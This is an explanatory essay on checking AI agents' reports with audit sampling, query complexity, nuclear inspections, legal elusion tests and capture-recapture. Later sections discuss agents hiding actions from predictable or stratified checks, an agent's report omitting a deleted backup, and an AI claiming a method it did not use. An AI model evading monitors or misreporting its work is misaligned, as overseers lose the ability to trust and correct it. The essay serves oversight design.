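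The formula assumes that every error has the same chance s of being caught. If the checker can't recognise a certain kind of error, s is zero for those errors and a larger sample won't help. This can happen when the AI that judges the tickets shares a mistaken belief about the refund policy with the AI that answered them. One way to estimate s is to mix in tickets with known errors and count how many the checker catches, but this only covers the kinds of error that someone thought to include.

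False alarms cause the opposite problem. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct tickets, a sample of 299 will almost always contain at least one flagged ticket, even if the agents made no mistakes. Someone therefore has to recheck every flagged ticket. This adds little work when the checker is a careful human, but an AI checker can raise many false alarms. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's AI checker wrongly flagged about a fifth of the supported claims.

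Under AS 2315, good planning, supervision and conduct can make nonsampling risk negligible. That may be reasonable for trained auditors comparing invoices with payments, but it seems optimistic for AI checkers that disagree with people this often.

A revised version of the paragraph on nonsampling risk in AS 2315 takes effect on 15 December 2026. It removes a reference to a standard that the PCAOB is withdrawing and leaves the substance unchanged. The PCAOB adopted the revision in May 2024 as part of a package built around QC 1000, a standard on quality control at audit firms. In August 2025, it postponed the whole package by a year, to the December 2026 date. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved further changes to QC 1000 in November 2026 and kept that date, as Prickett (2026) reports in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*.

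### Spot checks and the practice of audit firms

Suppose the manager opens the first 299 tickets on the list and finds nothing wrong. The rule of three would again give 1%, but here the figure has no basis. The rule works only if a wrong ticket is as likely to be sampled as any other, and with a spot check nobody knows how likely that is. The tickets at the top may be the latest ones, closed in the quiet hours when the agents had little to do. Checking 3,000 tickets from the top would have the same problem.

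Spot checks have other uses. A manager who knows that the agents struggle with cancelled subscriptions will find errors faster by opening those tickets than by drawing tickets at random. One wrong ticket is enough to refute a claim that all were correct. Reading a few tickets first also helps the checker decide what should count as an error. The AICPA counts a check of several inventory items as sampling if the auditor intends to project the result onto the whole inventory, but not if the auditor only wants to find errors in those items.

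In haphazard selection, which falls between spot checks and random sampling, auditors pick items without a system and try not to favour any kind. AS 2315 accepts it as a way to get a representative sample in tests of transactions and balances. Five of the six firms in Christensen and colleagues' survey allow it when they test controls, and only one of the five said that it then requires a larger sample. But a larger sample doesn't remove bias in how people pick, and the researchers cite evidence that auditors struggle to select unbiased samples without a random method. They also note that drawing a random sample is straightforward in Excel. Agents' actions are already in a database, so there is little reason not to sample them randomly.

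Audit samples are often much smaller than 299. When the firms test a company's controls, such as whether a manager approved each payment, the settings they reported imply samples of 22 to 59 items. They usually plan these samples expecting to find no errors. The smallest is for a tolerable error rate of 10% at 90% confidence, and the largest is for 5% at 95%. When they test transactions and balances, most samples contain 10 to 100 items.

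A company that wants to show that 99% of its tickets are right can't use these numbers. Auditors can accept high tolerable rates for controls partly because a payment with a missing approval may still be right. They also rarely rely on one test. One firm accepts 30% confidence from a sample when the risks are low and its other tests are effective, but requires 95% when the risks are high and its analytical tests are ineffective.

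An appendix to AS 2315 gives a formula for combining evidence in this way. If an auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing a material error, and expects the company's own controls to miss such errors half of the time and other tests to miss 30% of those that get past the controls, the sample's own risk of missing the error can be 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. At a tolerable error rate of 1%, the auditor then needs to check 110 items instead of 299.

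The manager could use the same reasoning if, for example, an automated check blocks half of all bad closures and customer complaints reveal most of the others. But the formula applies only if the checks are independent. If the automated check runs on the same model as the agents, it will probably miss many of the mistakes that the agents miss, and the manager should check all 299 tickets.

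## Why checking the claims cannot show what is missing

Suppose the checker has tested all 40 claims in the manager's report, with 95% confidence in the report as a whole, and all of them have passed. This required checking 26,640 items and took more than a working year. One agent deleted the only backup of the customer database on the night the report covers, but the manager still doesn't know, so the report doesn't mention it.

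### Items with no chance of selection

An item can turn up in a sample only if it is on the list the checker draws from. The deletion is not a ticket, a refund or an invoice, so it is on none of the lists behind the 40 claims. Its chance of selection is zero, however many items the checker draws. Checking every ticket, refund and invoice in full would not change that.

Under the PCAOB's AS 2315, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected. Drawing the sample from the ticketing system's list gives every ticket that opportunity. But when a manager wants to know what the report left out, the population is the whole record of what the agents did.

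Sometimes a claim does cover an omitted event. Suppose the line "routine storage clean-up" covers 6,000 deletions, including the deletion of the backup. A random sample of 666 would have an 11% chance of including that deletion. Even then, the checker might pass it, because the test is whether each deletion was part of a clean-up, and this one may well have been.

If careless reporting produces both false statements and gaps, a report whose claims all pass may be slightly more likely to be complete. But false statements and gaps don't always occur together, as Grok-4.6's reports in OverclaimBench showed.

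### The direction of a test

Auditors deal with this problem by choosing where a test starts. A company records its transactions in a ledger, but transactions also leave other evidence, such as orders, delivery notes and bank payments. In "vouching", an auditor starts from a ledger entry and looks for the evidence, to learn whether the recorded transaction is real. In "tracing", the auditor starts from the evidence and looks for the ledger entry, to learn whether the company recorded the transaction at all.

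The PCAOB's example is receivables, the money that customers owe. Auditors often test these by writing to customers in the ledger and asking them to confirm the amount. This helps catch invented debts, because the supposed customer will deny the debt or never reply. But according to the standard, auditors can't rely on it to reveal unrecorded receivables. A customer who is missing from the ledger doesn't get a letter. This is a nonsampling risk, so writing to more customers in the ledger would not help.

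To find missing entries, the auditor has to draw the sample from a source that includes them. The standard suggests using shipping documents to find sales that a company never recorded. Suppose a company shipped 10,000 orders and recorded 9,500 as sales. A sample of 299 recorded sales would contain no errors, but a sample of 299 shipping documents would contain about 15 with no matching sale.

To find unrecorded debts to suppliers, the standard suggests looking at later payments. A company can leave a December bill out of its year-end accounts, but the supplier will still want the money, so an auditor who checks which year each January payment belongs to will probably find the bill. A manager could similarly take a later problem, such as a failed attempt to restore customer data, and check whether the earlier report mentioned its cause.

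Tracing can still miss things, because goods may leave the warehouse without any document. In the running example, about 101,000 steps were never recorded, so a checker who samples the record cannot select them either. Finding them requires a second record that the account's author did not produce.

A ledger should contain every sale, so an auditor who finds a shipment with no entry has found an error. But the manager's report should leave out nearly all of the 10 million actions, so a checker who picks an action from the record and finds no mention of it in the report learns almost nothing until someone decides whether the action was material. Tracing works as it does in accounting only where the report is supposed to cover every item of some kind. For example, the checker can take the day's payments from the bank and see whether each supplier payment is among the 212 invoices in the report.

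### An agent's clean-up of 474 files

*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes a small case from July 2026, in which the writer had an agent clean up a folder of personal notes. The agent gathered the bookmarks into one table and deleted 474 files. Its report covered what the deleted files contained, why it had moved them into the table, and the few files it had kept. The writer counted the deletions, opened four of the kept files, compared about eight of the table's 723 rows with their source notes, and found that everything matched.

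Later that night, a separately written extraction found 196 more web addresses. The first conversion had taken only the first address from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. The corrected table had 919 rows, so 21% had been missing. All 723 original rows stayed in the table, and checking every one instead of eight would probably have found nothing wrong because, as the writer explains, an omitted address has no row to select.

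A sample drawn from the notes would have done much better. If the first conversion made one row per note, about 12% of the notes had lost an address. A random sample of eight notes would have included at least one of these about 65% of the time, and a sample of 25 about 96% of the time. But sampling works here only because the fault was common. To show that no address was missing, the writer recommends comparing the full inventory of notes with the table. A program can do that quickly because the rule for what belongs in the table is simple.

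Comparing totals is quicker still, but it can miss a loss. The writer built an exercise with five invented notes and several deliberately faulty tables. In one table, a wrong address replaced the right one, so the numbers of rows, different addresses and kept notes were all correct. Only comparing each address with its source exposed the error.

The writer had eight agents convert eight code repositories on the same night, and each reported success. Nobody had updated the shared document that tracked the project, because each agent had been careful to leave the others' work alone. All eight reports could pass a check, since updating that document was not part of any one agent's job.

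This is one person's experience with a folder of notes, so it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes. It also ended well because the version history still had the deleted files.

### Proving presence and proving absence

A checker can show that the report left out something material by finding a single example, such as the deleted backup, but can show that nothing material is missing only by ruling out every action in the record as a material omission.

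Computer scientists can make this difference exact. Number the actions from 1 to N. Let xᵢ be 1 if action i is material and the report doesn't cover it, and 0 otherwise. The report is complete if the list contains only zeros, and the OR function expresses this:

OR(x₁, x₂, …, x_N) = 1 if at least one xᵢ is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0

Query complexity is the study of how many entries of an input an algorithm has to read to work out an answer. In the University of Waterloo course notes *Query Complexity I*, the algorithm starts without knowing the input. It picks a position, reads the value there, and then either picks another position or gives its answer. The count includes only these reads, however much calculation the algorithm does.

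*Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) surveys several ways to measure the difficulty of such problems. One is the size of the smallest certificate, a set of entries that settles the answer whatever the other entries are. If the answer to OR is 1, any single entry equal to 1 is a certificate. If the answer is 0, the smallest certificate is all N entries, because any unread entry could be a 1. For the company's day, one omitted action, which takes five minutes to check, can prove that the report is incomplete, but proving that it is complete requires checking all 10 million actions, which takes 833,000 hours.

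A short proof may still take a long time to find. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, imagine an opponent who fills in the list while the algorithm reads it. The opponent answers 0 to each of the first N − 1 queries, whatever order the algorithm chooses. The last entry could still be 0 or 1, so in the worst case the algorithm has to read all N entries.

Reading in random order doesn't help either if the checker must never be wrong. The only certificate for OR on a list of zeros is the entire list, so every method that is always right has to read all of it. Randomness does help with some other problems. Arora and Barak show that an algorithm with a fixed order may need to read all three bits (values of 0 or 1) to find their majority, while one with a random order needs to read at most 8/3 on average.

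Buhrman and de Wolf also define a looser standard, under which the answer only has to be right with a probability of at least 2/3. Suppose there is exactly one omission, and a checker reports omissions only after seeing one. To find it two times out of three, the checker has to read two-thirds of the record. This is less reading than the stricter standard requires, but the amount still grows in proportion to N.

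The same logic applies to a stated claim that the agents closed every ticket correctly. The claim of 99% accuracy took few checks to test only because it can be true even if 4,120 tickets are wrong. Someone searching for omissions usually can't accept nearly that many misses. For example, a report that covers 99% of the day's catastrophes is inadequate if it omits the one involving the backup.

Claims that something did not happen can take even more work to check. Arora and Barak discuss networks in which each query reveals whether one pair of points has a link. It takes only m − 1 links to prove that a network of m points is connected, but proving that it is split in two may require confirming that as many as m²/4 links are absent. Suppose the report claims that the 5,000 agents in customer support had no contact with the company's other 5,000 agents. One message would refute the claim,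 but to confirm it, a checker who looked up each pair separately would have to check 25 million pairs.

### What the lower bound assumes

That checker would do better to search the message log by sender and recipient. The proof that OR needs N queries is correct, but it assumes a checker who must read the entries one at a time, with no idea which are more likely to matter. Later checking methods save work by removing these restrictions.

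The proof assumes that the record has no structure, so any action could be the material one and the others give no clue to which it is. In practice, some types of action are far more dangerous than others. If the only omissions worth finding were among the day's 30,000 or so hard-to-undo commands, N would fall from 10 million to 30,000, and checking them all would take 2,500 hours. But this could miss a harmful action outside that group, such as a change to a refund rule that looks like an ordinary file edit.

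Another assumption is that there is no index, meaning no prepared way to query many actions at once. A keyword search for deletion commands can cover the entire log with one request. A computer still has to read every entry, either during the search or when it builds the index, but that takes much less effort than having a person do it. But the search finds only entries that contain the keyword, so it can miss a script that deletes a database as a side effect.

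The proof also assumes that the checker has no helper. If an AI or a colleague points to the deleted backup, the checker can confirm the deletion by looking at one action, however long the record is. But if the helper reports that nothing is missing, no single action would confirm this. The checker can therefore accept a reported omission without trusting the helper, but not a report that nothing is missing.

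The model understates the checker's work in one respect. It treats materiality as a property of a single action, but the damage from Cursor's agents came from many commands issued at the same moment. The number of queries stays at N, because someone who has read every action has also seen every combination. But judging the combinations takes additional work in practice, and 10 million actions form about 50 trillion pairs.

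### Nuclear inspections before and after 1991

Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty in the 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for permitted purposes. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and the IAEA verifies the declaration. An IAEA training slide divides this work into verifying correctness, meaning that the country has not diverted the material it declared, and verifying completeness, meaning that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

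Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of the IAEA's inspection system, described the old system in a 2003 article for the Agency. Inspectors verified a country's initial report, then compared the accounts with the material at each declared location. Hooper considers this system reliable for declared material, but says it had "limited capability" to check whether declarations were complete. Inspectors tacitly assumed that the initial report had left nothing out, even though the agreements also gave the Agency the right and the duty to cover undeclared material.

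In Iraq, this approach missed a secret programme to enrich uranium. When inspectors went to the country's main nuclear research centre after the 1991 Gulf War, the highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors appeared to be intact. According to the Federation of American Scientists' guide to Iraq's nuclear programme, Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 covered only material that it had already declared under its agreement. Iraq had buried most of the equipment for one enrichment method, then dug it up and moved it between sites by convoy. The second inspection team found it, although Iraqi personnel fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed a convoy trying to leave. Checking the declared fuel more carefully would not have led the inspectors to this equipment.

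The IAEA's governing bodies responded by reaffirming that inspections should cover both parts. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* traces this to decisions made between 1991 and 1993, and a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021) adds a further decision in 1995. But inspectors also needed new powers. In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement that countries can sign. According to Hooper, the strengthened system includes:

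- information about all stages of a country's nuclear work, from uranium mines to waste, with access for inspectors
- short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site
- information about related research, and about the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment
- environmental samples from places that the country did not declare

Inspectors also began to judge each country as a whole instead of one facility at a time. They compare its declarations with satellite images, scientific papers, news reports, trade data and information from third parties. For example, they check whether its equipment imports fit its declared programme. They also examine the plausible ways it could obtain material for a weapon.

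With these measures, the IAEA can look for a secret weapons programme without searching every building in a country, because such a programme needs uranium, equipment and trained people, and each of these can leave traces in sources that the government did not write. In the terms of query complexity, the IAEA gained structure, an index and helpers. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) still accepts that absolute assurance is not possible and aims for "credible assurances" instead.

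The Agency also words its conclusions according to what it has been able to check. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material" had remained in peaceful activities in 75 countries. For another 61 countries with an Additional Protocol, it drew that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. It drew the same narrower conclusion for 31 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives almost the same figures for 2025, with 75 countries receiving the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. Nearly three decades after the board approved the protocol, it is still slower and harder to conclude that nothing is undeclared than to verify declared material.

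Even with wider powers, inspectors can take years to establish what a state left undeclared. In June 2025, the IAEA's director general reported that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. The agency could not determine whether that material was still outside its control.

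Assurance about completeness can make other checks cheaper. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon. If inspectors are confident that a country has no hidden plant for this, detecting a diversion of spent fuel is less urgent. Hooper writes that the IAEA lengthened its target time for detecting such a diversion from three months to one year for these countries. He expected the savings to pay for some, but not all, of the work on completeness.

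The manager has some advantages over the IAEA's inspectors. A country can stop cooperating, as North Korea did when inspectors found inconsistencies in its first report, and by 2003 the IAEA still could not judge whether that report was complete. The manager owns the record and can open any transcript. But the inspectors know what they are looking for, and physics limits the ways to get it. Nobody can list everything that might turn out to be material among 10 million actions by software agents.

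## Sampling the record for what the account left out

To find the deleted backup, the checker has to start from the record. The checker numbers the 10 million actions and has a computer pick some at random. For each one, the checker decides whether it is material and, if so, whether any of the 40 claims covers it.

It is best to answer the first question before opening the report, because a checker who already knows that the report omits an action may be tempted to call it unimportant. Judging an action usually takes some context, but not always the whole transcript. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading a few turns, for example five, on either side of the action.

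An auditor who finds one omission may have missed others, so it makes sense to keep looking. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted two rule violations in logs of financial agents and had AI auditors look for them. Depending on the test, the auditors reported exactly one of the two in 62% to 100% of tasks, and both in at most 33%.

### The chance of hitting a rare omission

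Suppose the report omits k material actions out of N, and the checker draws n actions, never the same one twice. The first omitted action escapes the sample with probability (N − n)/N, or 1 − n/N. If it escapes, the n sampled actions all come from the other N − 1, so the second omitted action escapes with probability (N − 1 − n)/(N − 1), which is slightly lower. Multiplying the k probabilities gives the chance that all of them escape, which is at most (1 − n/N)ᵏ. So:

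chance of hitting at least one omission ≥ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

For a 95% chance, the checker needs about n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)) actions. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, improve on this by replacing N with N − (k − 1)/2. They wanted a formula that election officials could use on a pocket calculator, and they prove that it never gives too small a sample and, at 95% confidence, never one more than three too large. For the company's 10 million actions it gives:

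| Omitted material actions | Share of all actions | Actions to check for a 95% chance of hitting one | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,994 | 250 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 29,900 | 1.2 working years |
| 100 | 0.001% | 295,000 | 12 working years |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 2.6 million | 108 working years |
| 1 | 0.00001% | 9.5 million | 396 working years |

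The top row is the same sample of 299 that tests a claim of 99% accuracy.

Suppose the company grows to 100 million actions a day. If a faulty reporting habit leaves out 0.01% of them, there are 10,000 omissions instead of 1,000, and a sample of about 30,000 actions still has a 95% chance of including at least one. But to have the same chance of finding a single lost backup, the manager has to sample 95 million actions instead of 9.5 million. The sample needed stays the same size when omissions make up a fixed share of the record, but grows in proportion to the record when their number is fixed.

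Inspectors in other fields usually plan their samples around the share of items a problem affects. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives US food inspectors the sample size needed to detect a violation that affects a given percentage of products. According to plant-health guidance from NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, sampling can show only that a pest is rarer than some level, not that it is absent.

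Rules that fix the sample as a percentage of the record don't solve the problem either. Aslam and colleagues criticise laws such as California's, which required officials to audit 1% of precincts, because that rate gives a 95% chance of catching a corrupt precinct only if about 300 or more are corrupt. By default, the verifier in *Transect* (2026), a tool that turns agents' logs into reports, spot-checks a 5% share. If the manager's checker searched a random 5% of the record for omissions, examining those 500,000 actions would take 21 working years. The sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one omission if there were 59, a 40% chance if there were ten, and a 5% chance if there were one.

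As with stated claims, a checker who recognises only a share s of the omissions needs a larger sample, because n/N in the formula becomes s × n/N. If s is 80%, the sample for 100 omissions rises from 295,000 to 369,000. For a single omission, no sample gives a 95% chance of detection, because even checking all 10 million actions would give only an 80% chance of noticing it.

As with tickets, reading whole transcripts instead of single actions works badly if the omissions are concentrated in a few transcripts. Suppose 1,000 omissions come from just ten of the 10,000 agents. The checker would need to read about 2,600 transcripts (2.6 million actions) for a 95% chance of opening one of those ten. Sampling 29,900 single actions would give the same chance of finding an omission. Plant inspectors have the same difficulty with pests that gather in one part of a shipment, and the international standard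 *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* has a separate calculation for that case.

### How many omissions would matter

The checker can sometimes work out k from the smallest harm worth finding. In an election, that harm is a wrong winner. Aslam and colleagues consider a county with 400 precincts of equal size and a winning margin of 1%. If a cheat would not risk switching more than 20% of the votes in any precinct, changing the result takes at least ten corrupt precincts, and auditing 103 precincts gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA similarly sizes its samples by the chance of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

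Sampling works for the company wherever there is a limit on the damage one action can do. Suppose the agents issued 20,000 account credits, none above $50, and the manager would want to know if $10,000 of them were issued wrongly. At least 200 credits would have to be wrong to reach that total, so a random sample of 296 has at least a 95% chance of including one. Checking the sample takes 25 hours. The backup has no such limit, because one command did all the damage, so k is 1.

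### Checking the riskiest actions first

A checker who expects more omissions among some actions can divide the record into groups, called strata, and check a larger share of the actions in the riskier groups. The PCAOB notes that a well-designed sample can meet the same objective with fewer items.

Suppose the checker can make 30,000 checks. If it spreads them evenly over the record, they have a 0.3% chance of including the deletion of the backup. If it instead checks all 30,000 of the day's hard-to-undo commands, the deletion is certain to be among them. But the checker doesn't know beforehand what kind of action the report left out. If there is an 80% chance that it was a hard-to-undo command, checking all of those commands has an 80% chance of reaching it, about 270 times the chance with an even spread.

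To raise the chance from 80% to 95%, the checker would have to examine three quarters of the other 9.97 million actions, which would take more than 300 working years.

Even 30,000 checks take 2,500 hours, so the risky group has to be smaller for a daily report. If 600 of the commands touched live customer data or backups, one person could check them all in 50 hours. *Seven simple steps* suggests warning signs for choosing whole transcripts: tool errors, runs that nearly reached their length limit, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. The guide covers AI evaluations, but a company could look for the same signs in its own logs.

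This depends on judging the risk correctly. In the AICPA's example of five large purchases and 400 small ones, an auditor who has checked the five may leave the others untested if any misstatement in them would be immaterial. This is fairly safe because the small purchases total $400,000 and can't be overstated by more than that. The harm from 9.97 million "low-risk" actions has no similar limit. A file edit that changed the refund rules could do more harm than all the deletions that day.

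The checker can test the risk judgement by sampling the low-risk group as well. If a sample of 299 actions includes nothing material, the checker can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the group is material. Sampling would expose a badly drawn boundary between the groups, but even after a clean sample, up to 99,700 material actions could remain in the low-risk group.

### Harm spread over many actions

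Suppose an error in a shared instruction makes each of the day's 30,000 refunds $2 too high. No single refund is worth reporting to the manager, so every refund in a sample of 300 passes, and the report omits the $60,000 loss. The sample contains plenty of evidence of the loss, but the checker has to estimate what the small errors add up to, as well as judge each refund. If the sampled refunds are $2 too high on average, the best estimate of the day's total overpayment is $60,000.

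This works only if the checker notices errors of $2. Aslam and colleagues describe an attacker who changes a few votes in each of many precincts, so that no precinct looks bad. Historical recounts in New Hampshire typically differed from the machine count by 0.5% to 1%, so manipulation of about that size might pass as ordinary noise.

Some harms consist of two or three actions that look harmless separately. For example, one agent adds a new supplier, and another agent pays it for goods that nobody ordered. A random sample that covers a share f of the record includes both actions with a probability of about f². A 5% sample has about a 0.25% chance of including both. To have a 95% chance, the checker would need to sample about 97.5% of the record.

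An auditor can have both actions and still miss a defect. Some of the defects planted in *Measurement Boundaries* show up in a single record, but others appear only when an auditor compares records or redoes a calculation. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) divided work among AI agents and planted four defects that spanned sections of the work. It reports complete runs in which the agents missed all four.

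A checker can do better by sampling groups of related actions instead of single actions. Each supplier in a sample of suppliers, for example, comes with everything the agents did with it, including its creation and the payment. Grouping by customer or shared file works the same way. But someone has to guess which grouping will reveal the harm. The clash between Cursor's agents, for instance, shows up in a list sorted by time but would be easy to miss in one sorted by agent.

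### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers use an elusion test to check what a document search has missed. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over the documents that fit the other side's requests, which lawyers call responsive documents. A company with millions of emails uses software to find likely candidates, and reviewers read those. For the test, the lawyers draw a random sample from the discarded documents and count how many are responsive.

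Deal Genius ran such a test in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent case about a neck fan. According to the ruling on FindLaw, it had discarded 590,706 documents, sampled 2,397 of them and found two that it should have handed over. At that rate it would have missed about 490, although with only two hits the true number could be from about 60 to 1,800.

The same test works on a search of the agents' record. Suppose an AI looks through the 10 million actions for material ones. It passes 100,000 to human reviewers and discards the other 9.9 million, and the reviewers find that 1,000 of the 100,000 are material. The checker then samples 2,995 discarded actions and finds nothing material. At 95% confidence, less than 0.1% of the discard pile is material. This sounds excellent, but 0.1% of 9.9 million is 9,900 actions. Recall is the share of all material items that a search has found, so the test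 shows only that:

recall > 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,900) ≈ 9%

A checker who took the clean sample at face value would report a recall of 100%. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that small samples can give this misleading impression of a perfect search. To show that recall is above 50%, the checker would need a clean sample of about 29,600 discarded actions. Showing that it is above 90% would take a clean sample of about 261,000, or 11 working years of checking.

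Legal teams often sample about 2,400 documents, as Deal Genius did. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that they do this because 2,399 documents are enough to estimate the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that people then assume the same margin for recall, when the real margin is several times larger. They say a sample of this size may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

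Reviewers can sample what a system discarded only if the system keeps a record of it. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes an AI code reviewer that filters out some of its own findings and keeps no list, count or log of what it removed. The paper argues that a run should not count as complete until someone has audited the dropped findings.

The test also misses whatever people lost before or after the software's search. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, in which 24 reviewers worked through 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. Software chose what they read next, based on their earlier decisions. The standard elusion test found nothing responsive in the discard pile, putting recall at 100%. An expert then judged 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had classified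 them. By his judgement, the team had found only 64% of the responsive documents.

The reviewers had read many of the missing documents and wrongly rejected them. These documents weren't in the pile that the elusion test sampled, and each wrong rejection also trained the software to look for the wrong things. The 64% is a rough estimate, with a range of about 53% to 74%, because the expert's sample contained only 73 responsive documents. The expert wasn't perfect either, and changed his mind on ten documents he had rejected when the researchers showed him an AI's reasoning about them.

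*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example with invented numbers. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as responsive and 750,000 as not responsive, and leave 4 million unread. An elusion test suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are responsive, which puts recall at 76%. Samples from the other two groups then show that only 225,000 of the accepted documents were responsive, and so were 300,000 of the rejected ones. Recall is therefore 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. ACEDS reports that courts in two large US cases, one against Uber and one about insulin prices, refused to accept an elusion test alone and required samples from all three groups.

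The bias of people who know they are judging discarded items may be harder to remove. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, studied barristers on a billion-dollar Irish lawsuit. They argue that reviewers apply stricter criteria in an elusion test, consciously or not, because every responsive document they find lowers the score. When the original reviewers ran the test, it gave a higher recall estimate than a fuller test did in five of the six categories that had both.

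Bringing in other reviewers did not reliably help. In one category, the original team's elusion test gave a recall of 89%, while an independent pair's gave 15%. In another, both tests gave almost 100%, which the researchers think happened because the category was so vague that reviewers could justify rejecting practically everything. "Material" is at least as vague a category. A checker can reduce the bias by mixing actions the search accepted with ones it discarded and hiding which is which.

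Losses also compound when a search has several stages. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of what reaches them, so the whole process finds 42%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend validating such a process with one sample from the entire collection. This is practical when relevant documents are common, as in the opioid archive, where about 7% were responsive. But if only 2,000 of the company's 10 million actions were material, a sample would need about 365,000 actions to include as many as the expert's 73.

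### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many omissions remain. Suppose two people search the record separately for material actions that the report leaves out. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's 40, which suggests a recall of about 50%. If so, the 30 are about half of the total:

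estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different omissions, so about ten remain. Because the counts are small, the total could plausibly be from 50 to about 70. Unlike an elusion test, this estimate requires no sample of the discard pile.

The method requires some strong assumptions, and *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four. The sources must be independent, so that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Researchers must be able to match entries across the two lists, every case must be equally likely to appear on a given list, and the population must not change between counts. A day's finished record won't change between counts, but its omissions probably won't all be equally likely to be found, since a deleted database is easier to spot than a subtly wrong refund rule.

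Suppose an account has 100 omissions, and both searchers can see the same 50 but none of the others. If one finds 40 and the other finds 30, they will have about 24 in common. The formula then gives a total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they have found 46, so they believe that four are left, when there are 54.

Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate total cases from the overlap between two lists. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of reported cases in southern Belgium in 2012, compared two such lists, but the microbiologists behind the second were also legally required to report cases. This could have made the lists overlap too much, in which case the estimated total is too low and the reporting looks more complete than it was. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, checking whether lists are independent takes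 at least three sources.

Two AI searchers are likely to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Better models don't seem to solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as capabilities improved. None of these studies measured searches for omissions, but models that make the same mistakes on questions probably overlook some of the same things in a log.

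Another danger is assuming that the list is complete once searches stop turning up anything new. *Context Engineering* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to AI-assisted review, suggests that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects. But reviewers with a shared blind spot would also stop finding anything new after a few passes. A person and an AI, or two people with different jobs, would be a better pair of searchers than two copies of one model.

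An AI may report a capture-recapture estimate without having used the method. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), researchers told an AI to use capture-recapture to estimate how many valuable documents a set of sources held. The AI named the method in its work but instead scaled up the result of a small sample. A repaired version gave a closer estimate that was still too high.

### Omissions on purpose

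An agent that wanted to hide an action, or a person controlling the agent, would put the action where checkers rarely look. Simple random sampling prevents this by giving every recorded action the same chance of being selected, which is n/N if the checker examines a share n/N of the record. This holds even if the agent knows the method, as long as it can't predict the draw. With a predictable check, such as reading every transcript that contains an error message, an agent can hide an action by avoiding error messages.

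Stratified sampling is riskier when an agent is trying to avoid detection. Suppose the checker uses 27,000 checks on the 30,000 hard-to-undo commands and 3,000 on everything else. An accidental deletion among those commands has a 90% chance of being checked. But if an agent knows the plan and can do the same damage with an ordinary file edit, that edit has only a 0.03% chance of being checked, a tenth of what it would be if the checks were spread evenly.

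Game theorists have studied such contests since the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications including arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out a simple version with one inspector and one possible violator. A violator gains G but incurs a penalty L if inspected. An inspection costs C and earns the inspector a reward R if it uncovers a violation.

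No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never inspects, the other player violates, which makes inspecting worthwhile. If the inspector always inspects, the other player behaves, which makes inspecting a waste. The only equilibrium is for both to act at random, with probabilities that leave the opponent indifferent:

inspection rate = G / L, violation rate = C / R

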